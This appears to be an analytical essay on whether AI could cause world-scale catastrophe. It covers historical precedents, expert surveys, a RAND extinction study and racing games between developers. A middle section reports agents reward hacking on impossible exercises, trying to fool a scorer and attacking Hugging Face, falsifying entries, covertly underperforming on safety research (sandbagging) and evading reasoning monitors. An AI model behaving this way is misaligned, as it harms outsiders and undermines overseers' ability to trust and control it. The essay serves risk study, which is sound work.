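The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how much damage one flaw can do when many organisations install the same product. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft put this at less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world because so many large organisations were customers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had been offline or ran other operating systems were unaffected, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

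The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was deliberate, but it went far beyond its target. Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine, and even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Backups limited the harm, as did a security patch that Microsoft had released months earlier and many organisations had installed. Luck also helped the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt its network from a copy of essential data that survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the local office before the attack arrived.

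The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a different kind of precedent for AI, because experts badly misjudged what their own device would do. The United States expected a yield of about six megatons when it exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, but the yield was 15 megatons. The designers had assumed that the more common form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, but it contributed substantially. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. However, the bomb had a fixed amount of fuel, so even a serious error in the physics could not keep the explosion going after the fuel was spent.

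None of these cases involved an adversary that could adapt. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An errant AI system might study each repair and look for a way around it. However, it would have fewer computers to hide on than the worm did, because the worm could run on ordinary computers of its day and a frontier model needs many specialised chips.

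The precedents are good evidence that one organisation's error can cause very costly disruption in many countries, including to its rivals and allies. They provide almost no evidence about loss of control or extinction. Even NotPetya did about a hundredth of the damage in Carlsmith's trillion-dollar step, and the affected companies that survived could rebuild.

### What do AI researchers expect?

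Expert surveys give very different impressions, partly because they cover different outcomes. The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed researchers in 2023. They asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using three wordings for different groups of respondents.

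*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used an open question instead and analysed replies from mid-2024. The newest of the surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

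| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 1,321 researchers | Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 661 researchers | Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 655 researchers | Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
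| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| Saeri and colleagues | Panel of 272 experts, rating risks in their own fields | Chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |

The 2023 answers are not fully consistent. Inability to control AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower figure, but it produced the higher one. All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so we cannot tell how much of the typical 5 percent was for extinction alone. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster.

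Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that its questions promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team's defence, replies that four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes all had medians of 5 or 10 percent. The result therefore does not depend on the wording of one question. But every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them cannot show whether mentioning it raised people's estimates.

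O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective, since their respondents worried much more about misuse, misinformation and jobs. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The O'Donovan survey also predates the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

Saeri and colleagues, whose figure looks the most alarming, use a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". They count anything that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would qualify. The experts they surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These estimates should not be added together, since the experts were not asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe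 and the outcomes are probably correlated. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

In September 2026, some people inside the leading companies gave much higher estimates of the chance of the worst outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Axios reported his comment alongside a statement by Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

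OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible" without action, and imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Neither gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

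These people know more than outsiders about the newest models, and Coxon quit his job over the issue. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so their views are not a random sample of informed opinion. Carlsmith admitted a similar problem among his own colleagues and friends.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In a 2025 study, RAND researchers set aside probabilities and asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

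The team concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but producing far more potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could in principle make the planet uninhabitable.

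Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, so the team judged extinction very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. Vermeer accepts that somebody might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

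The study is good evidence against treating extinction as the natural result of a serious AI failure, but much weaker evidence against the possibility of a shared catastrophe. A nuclear war that left scattered survivors would still ruin the developer that caused it and all its rivals.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that extinction need not happen quickly. If people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it needed and make some people work against the rest. That weakens the obstacles that depend on time, such as finding isolated communities or learning to operate without human help. But the objection assumes a permanent loss of control, which would first have to be shown to be likely, and it does not explain why the AI would want everyone dead.

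### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a much earlier link in the chain of conditions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and argue that societies can manage these dangers much as they have managed those of other powerful technologies. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades and describes the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track".

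Their case applies most strongly to access. However intelligent a system is, it has no power over a hospital or an electricity grid until somebody connects it, and organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes would be serious. A system would have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. One that followed its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would probably fail that test early, while the damage was still small.

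Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to respond too well for the whole chain of conditions to be met. Many defences work even when a system has the wrong goals, including monitoring, narrow permissions and equipment that shuts down safely. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. The recoveries from NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure fit their view well.

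AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the assumptions behind this, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control can be enough without alignment. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is some evidence against strict speed limits, but faster progress inside a laboratory does not mean that hospitals will adopt AI quickly.

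Good performance on minor tasks is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for most technologies, because a system that understood its situation well enough might hide its goals until it had more access. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but doubts that it would be common, partly because developers will be looking for it.

Slow adoption offers the least protection where AI does AI research. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor within days, without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore less convincing about a loss of control that begins inside the company that built the system than about attacks through infrastructure and other institutions.

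## What have AI systems already done that bears on the claim?

By December 2026, no AI system had caused harm on a global scale, but events that year gave the first substantial evidence about several of the conditions for such harm. The most important event came in July, when OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that can carry out long tasks on a computer, broke into the company Hugging Face without anyone having told them to attack it.

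### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an inquiry led by METR. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

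The trouble started with 198 of the 898 exercises, which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved and which may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached each answer.

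The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's longer technical report describes them more simply as looking for solutions online, which does not explain why they kept going once they had the answers.

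Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

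OpenAI had relaxed several safeguards for the test. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without the classifiers that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and its monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that the usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computers outside their task, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it got them.

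The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Other organisations were affected too. OpenAI counted four accounts at four services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which adds that the agents also got into the system of a customer of the cloud company Modal.

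Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever the agents tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the 11 most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

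OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. By then, agents had taken full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, where unusual activity had set off an alarm on July 19. OpenAI stopped the tests, restricted access to the main model involved and stopped training it. The company found no effect on customer data.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to end the test. A week later the agents overloaded the service that hosted their board, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The managers in charge had not understood what the board was. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 the agents had a new board.

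The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to dates that excluded the later attack on its own cluster, and it could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators could not question the main model. They also had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The figures for agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

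### One system or 1,200?

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If all running copies of a model count as one errant system, then one system carried out most of the break-in.

In other ways the agents were separate. They had different exercises, memories and computing budgets. They argued over tactics, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with one another's work. They had no central plan at the start, although a few agents later became coordinators and gave out hundreds of assignments.

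The copies shared a flaw that came from their training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and that this behaviour became more common during training. Copies that faced an impossible exercise therefore tended to react similarly. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the habit spread to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

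Running many copies can turn a rare behaviour into a likely one. Suppose each of 20,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86 percent. The other copies then only need to find the board, which is much easier than inventing it. In July, agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the agent behind the second did not know about the first.

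Once the agents could communicate, they did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent of similar ability could have done, even if it had run for a very long time. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results could help the others. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

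A developer therefore cannot count a thousand copies of a model as a thousand independent safeguards, because a copy that checks another's work may have the same blind spot. But copies that share a flaw do not necessarily share a purpose, and the refusals show that copies of one model can respond differently to the same situation.

### Cheating that spreads

During the break-in, cheating seemed to spread from agent to agent. Wijk and colleagues found that most of what the agents shared on the board came to be about ways to cheat. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the proportion of agents taking part in the attack quickly rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

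OpenAI says four patterns contributed to the break-in, including reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend) and agents adopting goals from other agents. Agents did not consistently distrust requests from other agents, and some stopped thinking about their own exercises and instead gathered access and credentials for the group. Some recruited for the risky experiments by pressing agents with little remaining computing budget to volunteer.

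These records cannot show how much of the cheating was due to influence. The agents most inclined to cheat may also have been the most likely to find the board, and copies with the same training could have independently decided to cheat. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show such messages to only a random selection of agents. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not limited to the main model, but both came from the same developer.

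### Worse safety research, without saying so

On November 4, OpenAI reported that some of its researchers had been complaining about its GPT-6 Astra model since August. They said that when they used it for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher got nowhere for days on a project to measure sabotage by AI models, then made progress quickly after switching to another model.

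To test the complaint, OpenAI created pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on AI capabilities. It used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work each model completed. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

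Open refusals explained little of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded them, IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. It was 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded cases where the model's reasoning mentioned secretly withholding help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

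That pattern suggests excessive caution more than a plot against safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, who thought the model might regard the tasks as "sketchy" but not want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy, though it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during the later part of training, and OpenAI has not established why.

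In everyday use, OpenAI found explicit decisions to give less help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. These low rates are probably underestimates, because most suspicious sessions contained no obvious decision of this kind and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them. The motive matters less if developers rely on such models to find the dangers in the next generation, because a researcher who wrongly concludes that a safety method does not work may abandon it whether the model meant to mislead or was only uneasy about the task.

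### Incidents at other companies

Agents from developers other than OpenAI have also misbehaved. METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* examined agents that AI companies had deployed internally in February and March. METR found that the agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, but had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat.

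These incidents make it hard to dismiss the break-in as one company's bad luck. They do not show how common such behaviour is, because a few dozen incidents could come from thousands of tasks or many millions. Ordinary testing may also miss some of it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not revealed. The company suspended access until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

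### Capabilities with worldwide reach

The agents at Hugging Face harmed a handful of organisations, but another AI system has found weaknesses in technology that almost everyone uses. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

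In July, OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws in JFrog software that OpenAI was using. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

Some of the relevant abilities are also in products people can buy. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", a lower rating, for biology and AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Given suitable tools and access, a model rated Critical can find new vulnerabilities and attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but those would have to hold against both malicious users and the model's own mistakes.

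### Which conditions does the evidence support?

| Condition for world-scale harm | Evidence from 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues something unintended | Strong: the break-in, the incidents that METR documented and Astra's poor safety work | A lasting aim to harm people or take power from them |
| It is capable enough | Strong for cyberattacks: the Mythos findings, the break-in and OpenAI's ratings | A demonstration that it could cause mass deaths or seize lasting control |
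| It has the access it needs | Moderate: agents reached the internet and several organisations' systems | Control of essential services, weapons or laboratories |
| It persists | Moderate: agents rebuilt their board, and later agents reused earlier work | Survival after the developer tries to shut it down |
| The wider response fails | Weak: OpenAI took a week to recognise its part in the attack | Damage that spreads faster than people can contain it |

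The evidence on the response is mixed. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, with the help of AI, and shut them out before OpenAI knew about the attack. But when its staff asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, safeguards meant to prevent attacks led the models to refuse much of the work because it resembled hacking. Hugging Face used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

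OpenAI responded much faster the next time containment failed. On September 20, another of its internal models reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Better results on a known problem may not carry over to others. OpenAI used the July events to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers.

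The July events show that an AI system can attack an outside company without malice and without a person ordering it to. They also show that many copies can fail together, and that a leading developer can misjudge its own containment more than once in a few months. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

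The agents were working on hacking exercises, many of them impossible, with unusually large budgets and few safeguards, so ordinary users' models might not have behaved the same way. They sought access as a way to pass a test, so it goes too far to conclude that they wanted power. Nobody can predict a catastrophe by multiplying the damage by an expected growth in capability, because controlling a few dozen servers is different in kind from controlling the world.

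The limited damage is not very reassuring, because the agents were not trying to do damage and made little effort to hide from people. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified entries. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the entries were meant to deceive the automated scorer. A system that used the same skill to deceive its developers could be much harder to detect and stop.

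OpenAI's mistake harmed OpenAI itself, as well as Hugging Face and a few users of other services, who had not agreed to take part in the test. No competing frontier developer is known to have lost anything important. The break-in is therefore good evidence that one developer's mistake can harm outsiders, but only weak evidence that it could ruin a rival.

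## Does a shared catastrophe remove the incentive to race?

A selfish developer that fears a shared catastrophe has a reason to hold back, but holding back would not protect it from a reckless rival and would probably lose it the prize. A small game illustrates this tradeoff.

### A game with two developers

Two developers each choose once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. A developer that wins the whole prize, transformative AI, gets a payoff of 1.

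- If both hold back, they share the prize equally and there is no risk.
- If only one races, it builds the AI first, with a 10 percent chance of disaster (p = 0.1).
- If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 15 percent (q = 0.15).
- A disaster cancels the prize and costs each developer D, whoever caused it.

D therefore measures how bad the disaster is compared with how good it would be to win. The probabilities are only examples.

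If the prize is worth 1, a lone racer has a 90 percent chance of winning it and a 10 percent chance of losing D, for an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1D. Its rival cannot win but has the same 10 percent chance of losing D, so its expected payoff is −0.1D. If both race, each has a 42.5 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of losing D, for an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15D.

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
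|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | −0.1D |
| Race | 0.9 − 0.1D | 0.425 − 0.15D |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when 0.9 − 0.1D is more than 0.5, so D must be below 4. Above this value, the cooperation threshold, a developer prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. If the rival races, racing is the better choice only when 0.425 − 0.15D is more than −0.1D, so D must be below 8.5. Above this value, the unilateral threshold, a developer holds back even if its rival races.

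| Size of D | Best reply to a rival who holds back | Best reply to a rival who races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 to 8.5 | Hold back | Race | Assurance game |
| Above 8.5 | Hold back | Hold back | Holding back is always best |

The risk of a shared catastrophe does not guarantee restraint. If a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good (D = 2), both developers still race. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if neither raced.

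Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. When D is 5, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same. That figure falls to 38 percent when D is 6 and 6 percent when D is 8. Developers need very little confidence in each other when D is near the top of the range, but near the bottom they may need inspections or other strong evidence that their rival is holding back.

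The cooperation threshold also depends on what the developers get for holding back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a similar game in which nobody gains anything if nobody builds the AI. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, mutual restraint in that game is stable only if the disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. In the game used here, four times as bad is enough, because developers who hold back still share the prize. An agreement to build AI slowly and divide the benefits should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban.

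D is hard to estimate for real people. Human extinction seems vastly worse than any commercial success is good, which suggests that D is enormous. But one reader of the essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought that way might value the prize nearly as much as they feared the disaster, and would race.

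### When a second racer adds no risk

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent whether one developer races or both do, so that q equals p. Against a rival who races, a developer expects 0.45 − 0.1D if it races and −0.1D if it holds back. The disaster term is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 0.45 however large D is. The rival's racing already creates all the danger, so the developer's own choice affects only who gets the prize.

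When D is above 4, this is still an assurance game, because a developer prefers to hold back if its rival does. No disaster is bad enough to make a developer hold back if its rival is certain to race. But if D is 100, a developer should hold back even if it sees only a 5 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

The unilateral threshold can be worked out for any level of risk as (1 − q) / (2(q − p)). With p at 10 percent, it is extremely sensitive to q:

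| Chance of disaster if both race | D above which a developer holds back even against a racer |
|---|---|
| 10% | None is large enough |
| 11% | 44.5 |
| 15% | 8.5 |
| 19% | 4.5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |

The 19 percent row describes two developers who each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, since the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. At 25 percent, the unilateral threshold is lower than the cooperation threshold of 4. If D is 3, each developer wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It can arise whenever a second racer more than doubles the risk, and whoever commits to racing first has the advantage.

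In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Polborn reaches a similar result when developers can choose any degree of caution. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI, and looser restrictions make the AI more competitive. A catastrophe occurs if any developer loosens its restrictions past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the risk depends only on the most reckless developer. A more careful developer can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every developer to be as reckless as possible, however much they all fear the catastrophe.

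Safer equilibria may exist too, but how safe they are depends on how much a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning. In one of Polborn's examples, two developers value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7 percent if a system that is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time, and about 42 percent if it wins 95 percent of the time.

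### When losing is also terrible

People who favour racing often object that a loser would go without the prize and might also live under a hostile power. Suppose a developer loses a further amount, L, whenever its rival wins safely. In the two-developer game, the cooperation threshold stays at 4, because nobody loses to a rival when both hold back, and a lone racer cannot be beaten. The unilateral threshold rises to 8.5 + 9.5L. If losing is as bad as winning is good, L is 1 and the unilateral threshold is 18.

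Fear of losing therefore cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes distrust more dangerous. When D is 6, a developer now needs to be 75 percent confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 38 percent. A developer will hold back while its rival races only if the disaster is more than nine and a half times as bad as losing.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, faced this comparison in 1942, when physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the air or the oceans. In a memoir that Polborn quotes, he recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By one account, he later decided that he could accept a risk of about three in a million. In the two-developer game, the cooperation threshold is 1/(2p) − 1, so a developer with Compton's limit would consider the disaster about 167,000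 times as bad as the prize is good. Polborn calls the idea of calculating so small a risk so exactly "pure fantasy", because the physicists' whole model could have been wrong.

### Racing to the precipice

Most of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum called μ (mu), and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety alone then determines the risk of disaster. If it is 0.7, the AI works as intended with 70 percent probability and causes a disaster with 30 percent probability.

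Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest took all of them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

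The disaster's value of zero is only the bottom of the scale and doesn't mean that the disaster is mild. With an enmity of 0.1, winning is worth 1 and losing 0.9, so the drop from losing to disaster is nine times the drop from winning to losing. That corresponds to a D of 9 in the two-developer game, while an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a D of 1. A team with low enmity therefore fears the disaster much more than it wants to win.

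How safe will the teams be if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own? With n teams, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. All the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning gives it s, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of εes/μ.
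4. However, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
5. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
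| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 60% |

Reducing enmity can thus make a dangerous race completely safe, in theory. Sharing the prize also makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a promise by every competitor to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity and a μ of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (giving the money away is 20 percent as bad as a disaster). They then have less to compete for, which lowers the effective enmity from 1 to 0.56. As a result, they take more care, and the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 10 percent.

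### Why knowing your rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race became more dangerous when teams had more information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

When every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team must drop its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when s is Δ/e, so at that safety level the second team has no reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level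 of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

If the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero at any enmity above zero, no matter how much worse a disaster would be than losing. Each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, just as two shops selling the same goods can keep undercutting each other's prices. The threat of disaster doesn't prevent this because, as in the two-developer game when a second racer adds no risk, a team that stays careful and loses does nothing to make the winner's AI safer.

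Private information is usually less dangerous than public information because only teams that know they are weak take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. But public information can be safer when enmity is low and ability matters little.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. At zero, each state has an even chance of winning regardless of performance, and at infinity the better performer always wins, as in the original model. At a decisiveness of 6, a state has a 65 percent chance of winning if its lead is a tenth of the performance it would give up to be fully safe.

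Luck generally makes the race safer, since cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory. Luck also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, it is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, letting the states see each other's abilities is safer, because a state that is far behind may learn it has no chance and stop taking risks.

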